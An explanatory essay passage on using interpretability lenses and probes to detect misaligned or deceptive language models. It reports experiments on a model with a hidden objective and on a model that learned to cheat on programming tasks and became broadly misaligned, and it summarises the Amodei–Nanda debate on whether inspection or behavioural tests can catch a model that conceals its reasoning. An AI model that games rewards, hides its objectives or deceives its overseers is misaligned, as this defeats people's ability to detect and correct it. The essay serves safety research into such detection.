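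The researchers also applied the lens to the model from the hidden-objective audit. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared near the top of the lens's list on ordinary questions, including "What is 17 times 23?". They never appeared in a comparison model without the hidden objective. The older logit lens didn't show them at the start of recipes or unrelated answers, the two places where a warning would have been useful. This addresses the problem of inactive computations, since the inspector didn't need a question that triggered the behaviour. But the researchers knew which two words to count, so the test wasn't blind.

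Another experiment followed a model through three stages of training. Researchers first trained it on documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then rewarded it on real tasks, where it learned to cheat and became misaligned more broadly. Last, they gave it safety training, but it remained misaligned on some programming work. On 40 ordinary programming requests, the lens showed words such as "secretly" and "trick" after the first stage, before the model had received any rewards. These words became more common when the model learned to cheat and less common after the safety training.

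That pattern supports inspecting early, because a warning sign was present before the bad behaviour developed and weakened before the behaviour was gone. But the signal may have weakened simply because the model had become less misaligned. The documents were also about cheating, so the early signal could have come partly from what the model had read rather than from a disposition to cheat.

These results don't establish that the lens would expose a model that deliberately conceals its reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that all strategic or misaligned thinking passes through the representations the lens can read. Their other experiments show that sufficiently automatic processing can happen without those representations, and they warn that a well-practised misaligned behaviour might too. The basic lens also covers only concepts that correspond to single items in the model's vocabulary.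 A word's absence from the lens's list is therefore much weaker evidence than its presence, which can be a very useful lead.

### Amodei's case for interpretability and Nanda's doubts

Amodei argued in 2025 that looking inside models could give developers a kind of control that testing can't. People can trick a model into giving dangerous answers in a huge number of ways, and developers now have to find these tricks one at a time. If they could see what dangerous knowledge a model has, they might be able to block the tricks systematically. He also expects better interpretability to allow the use of AI in finance and safety-critical work. Nobody can fully set the limits of a model's behaviour, and a few mistakes in these fields could be very harmful.

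A common argument extends this to deception. A sufficiently capable deceptive model can say whatever its developers want to hear, but faking its own internal processes seems much harder. Nanda used to accept this argument and now rejects it. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, which he wrote in response to Amodei's essay, he objects that it holds behavioural tests to a standard that inspection doesn't meet either. The errors in current tools would prevent very confident conclusions even if no model tried to hide anything. (He later noted that Amodei had not explicitly called interpretability the only reliable path.)

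Nanda also thinks behavioural methods have more room to improve than people assume. Developers can edit a model's written reasoning so that the model appears to have concluded it isn't being tested. They can question many copies of a model separately and look for inconsistencies, or set up situations that tempt the model to reveal its intentions. For the powerful systems that come before superintelligence, he would probably rank reading a model's written reasoning above inspecting its internals.

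A commenter replied that behavioural methods may look better in research than they would in practice. Companies work hard on how a commercial model's answers sound, so it may have learned to say reassuring things much more thoroughly than a research model has. Its internals could then be a more faithful source than its answers. Nanda agreed in principle but hopes some behavioural methods can work anyway.

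Nanda still thinks researchers should study models' internals. In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he called himself "a big convert to probes", which he described as simple, boring and effective. Wiblin, the interviewer, summarised him as thinking that the most ambitious vision for the field is probably dead. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda explained that his team had switched from trying to understand models completely to methods it could test on today's models. One of his examples was earlier Anthropic work on evaluation awareness, in which adding a simple direction to a model's activations worked better than more complicated methods.

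Amodei and Nanda agree that inspection is worth doing but disagree about how reliable it can become. Nanda acknowledges that he is predicting how research will go, and that a new training method or large numbers of AI systems working on interpretability could prove him wrong.

Even a correct detection may not convince other people. Another commenter on Nanda's post, who works on limiting the harm that untrusted models can do, doubted that evidence from internals alone would persuade them that a model is deceptive. A developer who finds a grass detector can confirm it by testing the model on a photograph of an empty field. If a probe indicates deceptive intent in a model that has never misbehaved, the developer has no equally simple way to check, and would have to decide whether to discard a very expensive model based on that result.
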